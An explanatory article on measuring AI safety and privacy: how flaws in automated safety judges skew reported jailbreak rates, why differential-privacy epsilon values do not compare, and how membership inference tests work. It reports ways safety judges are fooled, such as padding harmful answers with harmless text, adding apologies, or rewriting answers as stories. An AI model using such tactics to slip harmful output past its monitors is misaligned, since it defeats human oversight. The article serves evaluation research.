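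The audit cannot show which model is right, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum say explicitly that it does not judge whether a company's choices are legitimate or correct. The result also depends on the baseline models. Most of these were Western, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that Eastern ones could give a different result. The audit would also miss a fault that all the models share. If every model gave the same dangerous advice about doses, none would deviate. The method confirms a suspicion about a topic the auditor has already chosen, so it will not find hidden rules on other topics.

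The judge's scale is also less neutral than the general idea of a comparative audit. Someone had to decide that "factual objectivity" belongs at one end and "censorship" at the other, and the judge has to recognise both. The distance-based measure avoids this, but a large distance does not show how the answers differ. A comparative audit is therefore useful for finding undisclosed rules, but someone must still decide which answers a hospital or bank will accept.

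### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Suppose now that everyone agrees on the definition of "harmful" and only the judge makes errors. Let *a* be the true share of answers that are harmful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers it flags.

The flagged answers come from two groups. Harmful answers make up a share *a* of the total, and the judge flags TPR of them, which contributes TPR × *a*. Harmless answers make up the remaining 1 − *a*, and contribute FPR × (1 − *a*). On average, then, the test reports

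expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Both systems give harmful answers half the time (*a* = 0.5), and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each system's answers correctly. But the expected rate is 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. The table shows the error rates that produce this result.

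| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True share of harmful answers | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected rate | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

The judge misses more harmful answers from the first system and wrongly flags more harmless answers from the second. A larger test would not remove the 14-point gap, which appears even though the same judge is used for both systems. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

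The same formula applies to judges that choose the better of two answers, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). The win rates in IBM's test of correction models, for instance, measure the preferences of the panel of judge models, which may differ from people's preferences.

### Correcting a reported rate

Anyone who knows the judge's two error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true share:

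a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 for the first system and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 for the second, which removes the spurious difference between them.

The tester has to estimate TPR and FPR. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to do this with a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. It also shows how to calculate a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the calibration set and the test.

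That extra uncertainty can be large. Suppose the 0.46 came from 300 requests, and the tester estimated the judge's error rates from 100 hand-labelled answers, half of them harmful. The usual margin around 0.46 would be about 0.06 either way, while the margin around the corrected 0.50 would be about 0.16 by a standard approximation. With 1,000 labelled answers, the corrected figure's margin would fall to about 0.10. The uncorrected figure looks more precise, but its margin is calculated as if the biased judge made no errors.

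The formula works badly when TPR and FPR are close, because it divides by their difference, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error. The error rates must also be measured on answers similar to the ones being judged, so rates measured on one model's answers may give the wrong correction for another's.

### How judges perform

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open safety judges on 100 answers, half of which a majority of three human readers had labelled harmful. Another model then rewrote the answers as bullet points, news or stories while keeping their meaning. New human labels agreed with the original ones in at least 99 per cent of cases, so a good judge should hardly have changed its verdicts.

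| Judge | Harmful answers missed: original | Rewritten as stories | Harmless answers flagged: original | Rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

HarmBench's judge missed 12 more of the 50 harmful answers when they read like stories, an increase of 0.24 in its false negative rate. By the formula, the reported rate of harmful answers fell from 55 to 39 per cent, although half the answers were harmful both times. A jailbreak that asks for a story could therefore seem less effective than one that asks for a list, even if both work equally well. With only 50 answers in each group, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

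Eiras and colleagues also added harmless text before and after the answers, as an attacker might. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four on the original answers, then classified every harmful answer as safe.

Apologies can also mislead a judge. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judge models, all now old, on 2,303 pairs of answers with human labels. One test added an apology, such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this", to the start of an answer and left the harmful content in place. The judge compared the answer with and without the apology, and should have called the two versions equally safe. Most judges favoured the version with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 98 per cent.

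That figure comes from an artificial choice between near-identical answers. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared answers from two different models and added the apology to all the answers from one of them. That model's win rate shifted by up to 15 percentage points. Changing the order of the answers had a larger effect, of up to 29 points. A 15-point shift is enough to reverse many published rankings, and a correction model that often apologises could benefit from this effect in a test like IBM's.

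The judges agreed with the human majority on only 62 to 71 per cent of pairs. Judges that agreed more with people were not reliably better at ignoring apologies, so measuring agreement would not have exposed the problem.

Agreement can also be high because one verdict is very common. If 80 of 100 answers are refusals, a judge that calls every answer safe agrees with a perfect judge 80 per cent of the time but reports an attack success rate of zero. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) documents a similar case, in which small judge models agreed with a much stronger one on almost four fifths of answers. The small models still under-reported successful jailbreaks more than twentyfold, because they labelled compliant answers as evasive. On one set of answers they found no compliance, while larger judges and people found plenty.

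### Changing the judge

Beyer and colleagues made by far the largest comparison of judges. They ran ten attacks against 25 models and had two common judges, from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, label all 5,269,564 answers. StrongREJECT's judge gave lower success rates throughout, as the researchers expected from its stricter definition. The gap varied, reaching 25 per cent for some attacks and 24 per cent for some models, and a varying gap can change rankings. Without human labels, they cannot say which judge was closer to the truth, but where the two disagree, at least one must be wrong by any single definition.

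More recent judges still disagree. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, reports that two newly released judges differed by about 30 per cent in the success rates they gave for the same two models.

Changing the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on 24 per cent of requests to Claude Haiku and 40 per cent of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a judge based on fixed rules. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet. A buyer looking for the lower success rate would have chosen Haiku under the first judge and Sonnet under the second.

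Human labels also weaken part of Guan and colleagues' case that o1 is safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When an automated judge scored the answers to harmful requests, o1 had a lead that chance would rarely produce. But Beyer and colleagues point out that the original paper's appendix includes a human check, in which the two models scored 92 and 90 per cent for safety. If the models were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 38 per cent of the time. The automated judge had underestimated Claude's safety by 11 points and o1's by less than 5, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 12 per cent of Claude's safe answers, while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of o1's would be enough to explain its result.

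### Regulated advice

For a bank, the most worrying evidence comes from *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026). Six judge models assessed answers to requests in six languages. Some requests concerned advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions such as hiring, and others concerned violence, self-harm and crime. The judges answered six questions about each answer, including whether it was safe, whether it was a refusal and whether it carried enough warnings.

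Pairs of judges agreed 92 per cent of the time on whether English answers about violence and crime were safe, and their agreement score after correction for chance was 0.60. They agreed 74 per cent of the time on answers about regulated advice and decisions, but their corrected score was −0.04, no better than chance. Most judges called nearly everything safe, so they agreed often without showing any shared ability to pick out the unsafe answers. The results in the other five languages were similar.

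Much of this disagreement seems to be about what counts as unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the regulated answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. A bank's compliance department might well apply the same standard. But some of the labelling was also inconsistent. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled an answer safe in English but its Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked a warning, although the English version lacked the same warning.

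Vishnubhotla and colleagues used answers from only one model, GPT-4o-mini. They also did not collect human verdicts, so their study shows that the judges disagree but not which of them are wrong. That disagreement is already a reason for a bank not to rely on a general "safety" score for financial advice. A narrower question, such as whether the answer tells the customer that it is not a credit decision, leaves the judge less to interpret.

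### Panels and hand checks

Two common remedies, using several judges and having people check a sample of the verdicts, both help. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took the majority vote of a panel of three models, chosen partly because their biases ran in opposite directions. The panel was much less sensitive to irrelevant wording than individual judges were, and its verdicts matched human judgments about as well as those of the best individual judge. Apologies and the order of the answers still affected its verdicts.

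A majority vote cancels errors that differ between judges, but not errors they share, and it doesn't settle disagreements over definitions. If five of six judges accept investment advice from a bank's chatbot, the vote will accept it too, regardless of the regulator's view. Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that adding judges with different ideas of safety can make results more variable.

Recent panels of automated judges still make many mistakes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested a panel of three against 600 human labels. The panel matched the human label on 89 per cent of answers and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of failed jailbreaks, but it missed 23.6 per cent of successful ones, including 33 per cent of those in biology and 11.4 per cent of those in cybersecurity. If the true success rate were 40 per cent in both fields, the panel would report about 27 to 29 per cent for biology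 and 35 to 37 per cent for cybersecurity, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model was safer on biology.

Even a false positive rate of 2.3 per cent matters when an attack gets many attempts, because each harmless answer could be misjudged as harmful and counted as a success. If the errors were independent, this would happen at least once in 100 harmless answers to one request about 90 per cent of the time.

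The panel behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) has the opposite weakness. It was designed to miss few harmful answers, and it misses 16.4 per cent, but as a result it flags 37.9 per cent of safe ones. If those rates applied to every system, a perfectly safe one would have a reported rate of 38 per cent. Systems with true rates of 10 and 20 per cent would have reported rates of about 42 and 47 per cent, so a system that gave harmful answers twice as often would look only slightly worse.

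The benchmark's documentation therefore advises against reading its rates as precise estimates, and the benchmark grades each system relative to a fixed reference system. Relative grading is sensible when errors affect all systems alike, but it cannot correct for a judge that is harsher on one system than on another, as the automated judge was on Claude.

Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. This is enough to catch a judge that fails badly, such as one that misses half the harmful answers, but too few to measure error rates precisely, especially if the sample is random and only ten answers are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to report the judge's performance separately for each model and each attack, which requires still more labels.

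Beyer and colleagues concede that there are reasons to accept flawed judges. Language is ambiguous, no set of rules will cover every answer, and automated judges are the only practical way to label millions of answers. Researchers also keep improving the judges and the definitions. These are fair reasons to use automated judges, but they don't justify leaving the judges' error rates out of the results.

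People disagree about harm too, and according to the documentation for the MLCommons benchmark, this limits how well any judge can match human labels. The correction formula estimates the rate the human labellers would have reported if they had read every answer. The corrected rate therefore includes the seven borderline political requests if the labellers would have counted them as violations.

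## Why differential privacy figures do not compare

A model with an epsilon of 2 is not necessarily more private than another developer's model with an epsilon of 8, even though epsilon, the main number in a differential privacy guarantee, comes from a proof. The proof is about the training procedure, so the developer can calculate epsilon without reading any of the model's answers. It also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

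A model with a lower epsilon is sometimes more private than one with a higher epsilon, but comparing the two values is often not enough to tell. Epsilon limits how much one unit of data can affect the result, and developers choose different units. They also set delta, the guarantee's other parameter, differently and leave different parts of their work out of the calculation. Even when all of this matches, two models with the same epsilon can leak very different amounts of information in practice.

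### The definition

The definition compares two training runs. One uses a dataset D, and the other uses D′, which is identical except that one unit of data, such as one email, is missing. Training involves random choices, so each dataset could produce many different models. A training procedure M is differentially private with parameters epsilon (ε) and delta (δ) if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

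Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 when epsilon is 1, about 55 when it is 4 and about 2,981 when it is 8.

Suppose a hospital trains a chatbot on patient notes, and S is the set of models that give the right diagnosis when someone asks about a particular patient. Without that patient's note, one training run in 1,000 might produce such a model by luck. Ignoring delta, including the note can raise this to at most 2.7 in 1,000 if epsilon is 1. If epsilon is 8, the bound is 2,981 in 1,000, which is practically no limit.

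Delta is a small allowance on top of the limit set by epsilon. A procedure that did nothing except publish each patient's note with probability delta would satisfy the definition even with an epsilon of zero. With a million notes and a delta of one in a million, it would publish one note on average, so delta should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* that delta is not the probability that the epsilon limit fails, though people sometimes describe it that way. In their example, employees answer yes or no to whether they feel supported by their manager, who then sees a noisy count. The manager starts out 50 per cent sure that a certain employee said no. With an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of zero, the manager's belief has to stay between 48 and 52 per cent. With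 a delta of one in ten million, they prove that it stays in that range with a probability of at least 99 per cent. If delta were the probability of failure, that guarantee would be 99.99999 per cent.

### Training with clipping and noise

In ordinary training, the software draws a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how to change the parameters so that the model predicts that example better. The software averages the gradients, adjusts the parameters accordingly and repeats this many thousands of times. DP-SGD, the standard private version, changes this process in three ways.

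The first change is clipping, in which the developer sets a cap on the length of each example's gradient and the software shrinks any gradient that exceeds it. If the cap is 1, a gradient of length 5 is divided by 5 and one of length 0.5 stays as it is. A very unusual patient note might have a gradient of length 50, but after clipping it has no more influence than an ordinary one.

The software then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise drawn from a normal distribution to every number in the total. The size of the noise depends on the cap. Because no example can contribute more than the cap, the noise makes it hard to tell whether any one example was in the batch.

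The last change is to keep track of the total privacy loss. Each update reveals a little about the data, and these losses accumulate. Two updates with an epsilon of 0.1 each have a combined epsilon of at most 0.2, but simple addition over thousands of updates greatly overstates the total. Developers therefore use a program called a privacy accountant, which calculates a tighter total from the amount of noise, the share of the data in each batch and the number of updates. They usually choose epsilon and delta first, then use the accountant to work out how much noise they need.

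The total privacy loss that an accountant calculates is valid only if the training matches the accountant's assumptions. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that they shuffled their data into batches, while their accountant assumed that each example had an independent chance of entering each batch. They call this common practice and cite recent work showing that it can understate the privacy loss.

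### An attacker's best odds

Epsilon is easier to interpret as a limit on an attacker. Suppose someone has the finished model and knows everything about the training data except whether one particular note was in it. They examine the model and guess "in" or "out". Let S be the set of models for which they would guess "in". If the note was missing, the probability of S is the attacker's false positive rate, and if the note was there, it is the true positive rate. With delta near zero, the definition gives

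true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate.

Applying the definition to the models for which they would guess "out" gives a second limit:

true positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false positive rate).

Both limits hold, so the lower one counts. The table shows the result for an attacker who wrongly guesses "in" for 1 per cent of absent notes. Its last column uses a formula from Kazan and colleagues for how far the attacker's belief that the note was present can move from an initial 50 per cent.

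| Epsilon | Highest true positive rate at 1 per cent false positives | Highest belief, starting from 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88% |
| 4 | 55% | 98% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At an epsilon of 1, an attacker trying to tell whether a record was in the training data can do only slightly better than guessing, while at 8 the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Both limits assume an attacker who knows nearly everything. Real attackers may do much worse, and researchers use membership inference attacks to test this.

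### A record or a person

The table describes protection for one unit of data, and the developer decides what a unit is. Kazan and colleagues list several units from real systems, including one user, one user per day, and whether a user made a trip in a given week. NIST's glossary entry for *event-level privacy* defines a unit as small as a single transaction or row. Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024) write in *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* that the unit protected in machine learning is commonly one training example, even if a user can contribute many.

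The difference can be enormous. Suppose a bank trains a model on customers' messages, with each customer contributing up to 100, and reports an epsilon of 0.1 per message. To find the guarantee for a whole customer, remove the messages one at a time. Removing the first changes any probability by a factor of at most e^0.1, removing the second changes it by at most another e^0.1, and so on. After 100 messages the factor is

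(e^0.1)^100 = e^10, or about 22,000.

The epsilon per customer is therefore 10. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, an attacker's highest possible true positive rate is 1.1 per cent for a single message but over 99.99 per cent for a customer. Delta grows even faster, because the delta added at each step is multiplied by the factors from all later steps. A delta of one in a million per message becomes about 0.21 per customer.

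This conversion gives a worst case, and a separate analysis of whole customers might produce a lower figure. The bank could also limit each customer to ten messages, which would bring the epsilon per customer down to 1. But to enforce that limit, it has to know which messages came from the same person. Amin and colleagues point out that this may mean keeping identifiers it would otherwise delete. If a company uses browser cookies as identifiers, someone who regularly clears them counts as several users, so people who clear cookies to protect their privacy may get less protection than other users.

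A guarantee for "users" sometimes protects some of them less than others. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a data release that protected individual actions and set the noise so that 99 per cent of users had a given user-level guarantee and the most active 1 per cent had a weaker one. Adding inactive users to that dataset would have weakened the guarantee for others, because more of the original users would then have been in the most active 1 per cent.

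### VaultGemma's stated unit

Google, for example, states the unit clearly for VaultGemma, an open model with one billion parameters that it trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (fragments of text), or roughly 750 English words.

The developers packed text into sequences of fixed length, so one sequence may contain several short documents, and a long document may be split across many sequences. They also sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. Repeated sequences count as separate units under the guarantee. If one person's details appeared in seven sequences, the same conversion as for the bank would give an epsilon of up to 14 for those details. The figure would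 be higher for someone whose details appeared on hundreds of web pages.

The measured leakage was much lower than these ceilings allow. Sinha and colleagues took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near-exact copies, whereas all the Gemma models trained without differential privacy copied text at detectable rates. This is encouraging, but the test only measures whether the model copies text when given the preceding passage.

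VaultGemma also shows why few developers train with differential privacy. The noise in each update is the same size whatever the batch size, so training needs large batches to reduce the noise's relative effect. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences. Even so, the model scored 11 per cent on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40 per cent for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. Sinha and colleagues compare its usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

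### Delta, tuning and pretraining

Two developers who protect the same unit may still choose different deltas. Most private procedures satisfy the definition for many pairs of epsilon and delta, and a larger delta allows a smaller epsilon. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) show in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that a realistic procedure with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10^−9 can be more private in every respect than one with an epsilon of 6 at a delta of 10^−5. Developers often set delta according to the size of the dataset, so figures for different datasets usually have different deltas.

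Reported epsilons can also omit the privacy loss from tuning. Developers normally train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the best. If they compare the versions using private data, their choice reveals something about that data. Hu and colleagues follow earlier work in leaving this loss out of their reported epsilon. Adding up an epsilon of 8 for each of 60 versions would give 480. That total would greatly overstate the privacy loss if only the selected model were released, but the true loss would not be zero.

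Data analysts face a similar problem because they may run dozens of exploratory queries before settling on a question. Amin and colleagues at Google say one analyst could easily reach an epsilon of 50 or more in a single session. Even choosing a cap by looking at the private data can invalidate the formal guarantee.

The largest omission from a privacy figure is often pretraining, when a model sees most of its data. A hospital might fine-tune an ordinary pretrained model on patient notes with an epsilon of 2, but that figure covers only the notes. The model may already have memorised personal details from the internet, and private fine-tuning does not remove them. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

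Developers have a strong reason to pretrain on public data, because it avoids much of the accuracy loss that differential privacy causes. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) gives an example of this loss from image recognition. The best non-private model gets about 90 per cent of a standard test right, whereas a model trained entirely with differential privacy at an epsilon of 8 gets 39.2 per cent. But Cyffers argues that the small epsilons produced with public pretraining often come from unfair accounting, because the public and private datasets overlap. If a private record also appears in the public data, the accounting should include both copies.

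### Different leakage at the same epsilon

Hu and colleagues tested whether two models would leak similar amounts if their developers agreed on all of this and reported the same epsilon and delta. The models they used are now old. They fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 on about 33,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which contained secrets such as phone numbers. They also fine-tuned Llama-2, at 7 and 13 billion parameters, on TOFU, a dataset of invented author profiles in which the secret was each author's genre. They checked that the models had not seen the fine-tuning data in pretraining.

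For each target epsilon (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16), they varied the batch size, the number of updates and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. They recalculated the noise each time to keep epsilon the same. They tested 60 combinations for each Llama-2 setup, 23 for the small GPT-2 model and 15 for the large one, and trained every combination several times with different random seeds.

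Hu and colleagues kept only reasonably useful models, because a model that learns nothing from the data cannot leak it. They discarded any model that achieved less than 90 per cent of the best model's improvement over the pretrained one at predicting unseen text. To measure leakage from Llama-2, they asked the model which genre each author writes in and counted how often its answer contained the correct genre. For the emails, their main measure compared the length of a secret with the length of the shortest prompt that made the model produce it.

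At an epsilon of 8, some of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models revealed the genre for more than 80 per cent of the authors, while others revealed little about them, even though all had the same starting point, training data and delta. Changing the random seed made much less difference than changing the settings. The spread in results grew with epsilon, model size and dataset size.

The most extreme result comes from a version of TOFU enlarged fourfold with paraphrases. The guarantee covers one training sample, so a fact stated in four samples could have an epsilon of up to 32. Even an epsilon of 8 puts the upper limit on an attacker's success rate above 99.9 per cent. The leakage therefore does not contradict the guarantee, but protecting samples rather than facts cannot explain why models trained on identical data differed so much.

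Part of the difference came from the settings developers normally prefer. Larger batches, more updates and higher learning rates all tended to make the models more useful but also leak more. Hu and colleagues suggest using a lower learning rate and more computation when the product of the two is fixed, and larger batches with fewer updates when computation is fixed. In their tests, models chosen by rules like these leaked much less than models chosen only for usefulness.

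The study could not fully explain the spread in leakage. The models may have had different true epsilons, all below the reported one, but estimates of these from attacks on the models had almost no correlation with leakage (−0.13). The attack may have been too weak to find a relationship. Measuring the worst-protected secret instead of the average gave similar results.

### Why epsilon cannot serve as a certificate

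Hu and colleagues conclude that regulators cannot use epsilon to certify models trained with DP-SGD. They start with simpler methods, such as adding noise to a published count, where one number sets the amount of noise. Increasing that number lowers both epsilon and the privacy risk, so a regulator could test one release, find the risk acceptable and approve every release with the same or a smaller epsilon.

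Many combinations of DP-SGD settings give the same epsilon but different leakage. A regulator who happened to test one of the safer Llama-2 models might approve an epsilon of 8, and would then also approve the model that reveals over 80 per cent of the genres. Even a model with an epsilon of 6 might leak more than the one the regulator tested.

This objection is strong against a limit based on measured leakage from one model, but weaker against one based on the mathematical ceiling on leakage. If a regulator required an epsilon of 1 per person, with a tiny delta, no attacker could detect more than about 2.7 per cent of the people in the data at a 1 per cent false positive rate, whatever the settings. However, a limit this strict would make many models much less useful. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a theoretical ceiling could help, but note that none is generally available for measures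 based on prompt length, such as theirs.

If the developer did the accounting correctly, the ceiling applies to every model with that epsilon, including the leakiest. It holds however much computing power an attacker has, and nothing anyone later does with the model can weaken it unless they go back to the private data. An organisation that releases several models trained on the same data can calculate a combined limit for them. Cyffers contrasts this with k-anonymity, an older method that makes each person's record look the same as several others, which can fail if someone applies it twice to one dataset.

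### Proposals for better reporting

One remedy is to publish everything a reader needs to interpret epsilon. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which NIST issued as Special Publication 800-226, helps organisations understand and compare differential privacy claims. NIST says that a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use and adopt, and that there is "no simple answer" for balancing privacy with usefulness.

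*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft by Near and Darais (2023), shows two guarantees with the same epsilon that are not directly comparable because their deltas differ, and two with the same epsilon and delta that are not comparable because their units differ. They call the draft "a first step toward building standards". They want a future standard to specify settings or solutions for all the hazards they describe, and they expect it to make certification possible. If Hu and colleagues are right, a standard for language models would need to cover more than epsilon, delta and the unit.

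In *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) propose a privacy label similar to the nutrition label on food. They interviewed 12 experts from 10 organisations, who agreed that public systems should disclose epsilon, delta and the privacy unit, but agreed less on the normal ranges for some parameters. Experts need the label too, because in one data release a confusing description of the unit led researchers to think that the guarantee was weaker than the publisher claimed. A label would show how guarantees differ, but readers could not use it to tell whether an epsilon of 2 per document is better than an epsilon of 6 per person.

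Another remedy, proposed by Gomez and colleagues, is to replace epsilon and delta with a single parameter, μ, from Gaussian differential privacy. A procedure has a guarantee of μ if detecting one unit of data is at least as hard as telling whether a single random number was drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ. If μ is small, the curves overlap almost completely and an attacker can do little better than chance. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the highest possible true positive rate is 3.4 per cent when μ is 0.5 and 37 per cent when μ is 2. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), which introduced the idea, describes a μ of 0.5 or less as reasonable and states that at 6 or more "almost nothing is being promised".

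The μ parameter of Gaussian differential privacy can describe DP-SGD much more accurately than a single pair of epsilon and delta. In one example from Gomez and colleagues, a full analysis shows that an attacker with a false positive rate of 10 per cent has a true positive rate of at most 61 per cent. Someone who knew only epsilon and delta would calculate a limit of 99.95 per cent, which makes a useful guarantee look almost worthless. Because people are used to epsilon, *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) gives ways to convert an epsilon into a μ that allows the same attack success.

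Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, prefer to keep the epsilon scale, arguing that μ is not directly comparable with epsilon and can be a loose summary when the noise is not Gaussian. Their method takes the attacker's highest true positive rate at a chosen false positive rate and finds the epsilon that would give the same maximum with a delta of zero.

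They apply this to the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau reported an epsilon of 19.61 for one set of population data. The equivalent epsilon is about 4.25 at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, 2.94 at 5 per cent and 3.18 at 10 per cent. By the formulas above, these limit an attack's true positive rate to about 70, 95 and 96 per cent respectively. The guarantee therefore gives meaningfully more protection than 19.61 suggests, which is almost none, but it still allows a very successful attack in the worst case.

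Terada and colleagues complain that an organisation can choose delta to get a smaller epsilon. Their own method has a milder version of this problem, because someone could publish only the figure of 2.94. They recommend stating the false positive rate alongside it. The full curve preserves the original limit exactly.

This method and μ mainly fix the problem with delta. Readers still cannot learn the privacy unit, the tuning runs or the pretraining data from either. Hu and colleagues add that even a complete list of epsilon and delta pairs may not capture the effect of the learning rate.

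### Whether choosing epsilon is the real problem

Cyffers argues that choosing epsilon is hard because privacy risk is hard to estimate, since it depends on who receives the information and under what conditions. Any rigorous alternative would face the same difficulty, so Cyffers rejects the common complaint that not knowing which epsilon to choose makes differential privacy impractical. This complaint may lead organisations to choose methods with no guarantee, which look simpler only because they do not quantify the risk.

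One example in the paper uses a classic survey method for sensitive yes-or-no questions. People use coin flips to decide whether to answer truthfully, so that 75 per cent of the recorded answers are true. This has an epsilon of about 1.1. If people instead chose their favourite from 3,790 emoji, with the same epsilon, over 99.9 per cent of the recorded answers would be false. For 75 per cent to be true, epsilon would have to be about 9.3, which most people would consider very high.

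Cyffers compares a yes-or-no survey with a survey of favourite emojis to argue that a large epsilon can be less alarming than it looks. Answers are equally likely to be true in both surveys, although the emoji survey has a larger epsilon. But an attacker could guess a yes-or-no answer half the time without seeing the response, and a favourite emoji almost never, so the emoji survey reveals much more. The two surveys are equally private if one measures privacy by the chance that an answer is true, but not if one measures it by how much someone learns from the answer.

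Amin and colleagues are less optimistic, arguing that using differential privacy in practice requires answering the same messy questions it was supposed to make unnecessary, such as whom to protect and which releases to count. At an epsilon of 50, some systems may be acceptable and others clearly unacceptable, and the formal guarantee is not enough to tell them apart.

Cyffers also says that any privacy score has to be interpreted in context, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. The case against replacing differential privacy with methods that offer no guarantee is convincing, but it does not help much in comparing two systems that both use differential privacy. A hospital choosing between an epsilon of 2 per document and an epsilon of 6 per patient still needs to know how many documents each patient has.

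## Testing whether a model reveals its training data

Even if the hospital knew how many documents each patient has, epsilon would give it only an upper limit on what a model can leak. To learn how much a model actually leaks, researchers attack it. In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and tries to tell whether it was in the training data. In extraction, the attacker tries to make the model write out training text. Someone could have matched or beaten many of the high success rates published for membership inference on language models without using the model.

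### The membership game

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test as a game. The tester has a set of texts that the developer trained the model on, called members, and a set that the developer did not, called non-members. The tester flips a fair coin, draws a member for heads or a non-member for tails, and gives the text to the attacker. The attacker uses the model to compute a score for the text and guesses "member" if the score is beyond a chosen threshold. They repeat this many times.

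The simplest score is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text. Models usually predict a text better after training on it, so a low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. But a standard consent form will also have a low loss, because its wording is predictable. Other scores are meant to correct for this. The Zlib attack accounts for how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, since predictable text tends to compress well. The Min-K attack uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities.

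A strict threshold produces few false positives but also detects few members. Many researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold and report the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a random member gets a more member-like score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

The AUC is an average over all the texts, so it can hide serious harm to a few people. For example, two attacks might be tested on a model trained on 100,000 patients' records, with 100,000 other patients' records for comparison. The first attack works slightly for everyone and has an AUC of 0.60. The second identifies 2 per cent of the members with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and has an AUC of 0.51. If both thresholds are set so that each attack wrongly flags one non-member in 1,000, the first attack finds about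 300 members (if its scores follow bell curves) and the second finds about 2,100. About 95 per cent of the patients flagged by the second attack are members.

Measuring the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1 or 0.1 per cent, would show the danger of the second attack. A low false positive rate also matters because members rarely make up half of the records a real attacker tests. If one candidate record in 100 is a member, an attack with a 5 per cent false positive rate wrongly flags 4,950 records in every 100,000. Even if it also finds all 1,000 members, about five out of six flagged records are not members.

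### Membership without extraction

The mere fact that someone's record was in the training data, known as membership, can be sensitive. If a clinic trains a model only on the notes of patients with HIV, learning that someone's note was in the data reveals the diagnosis. When the text of the record is the secret, the concern is extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce that text. A test for one of these leaks can miss the other.

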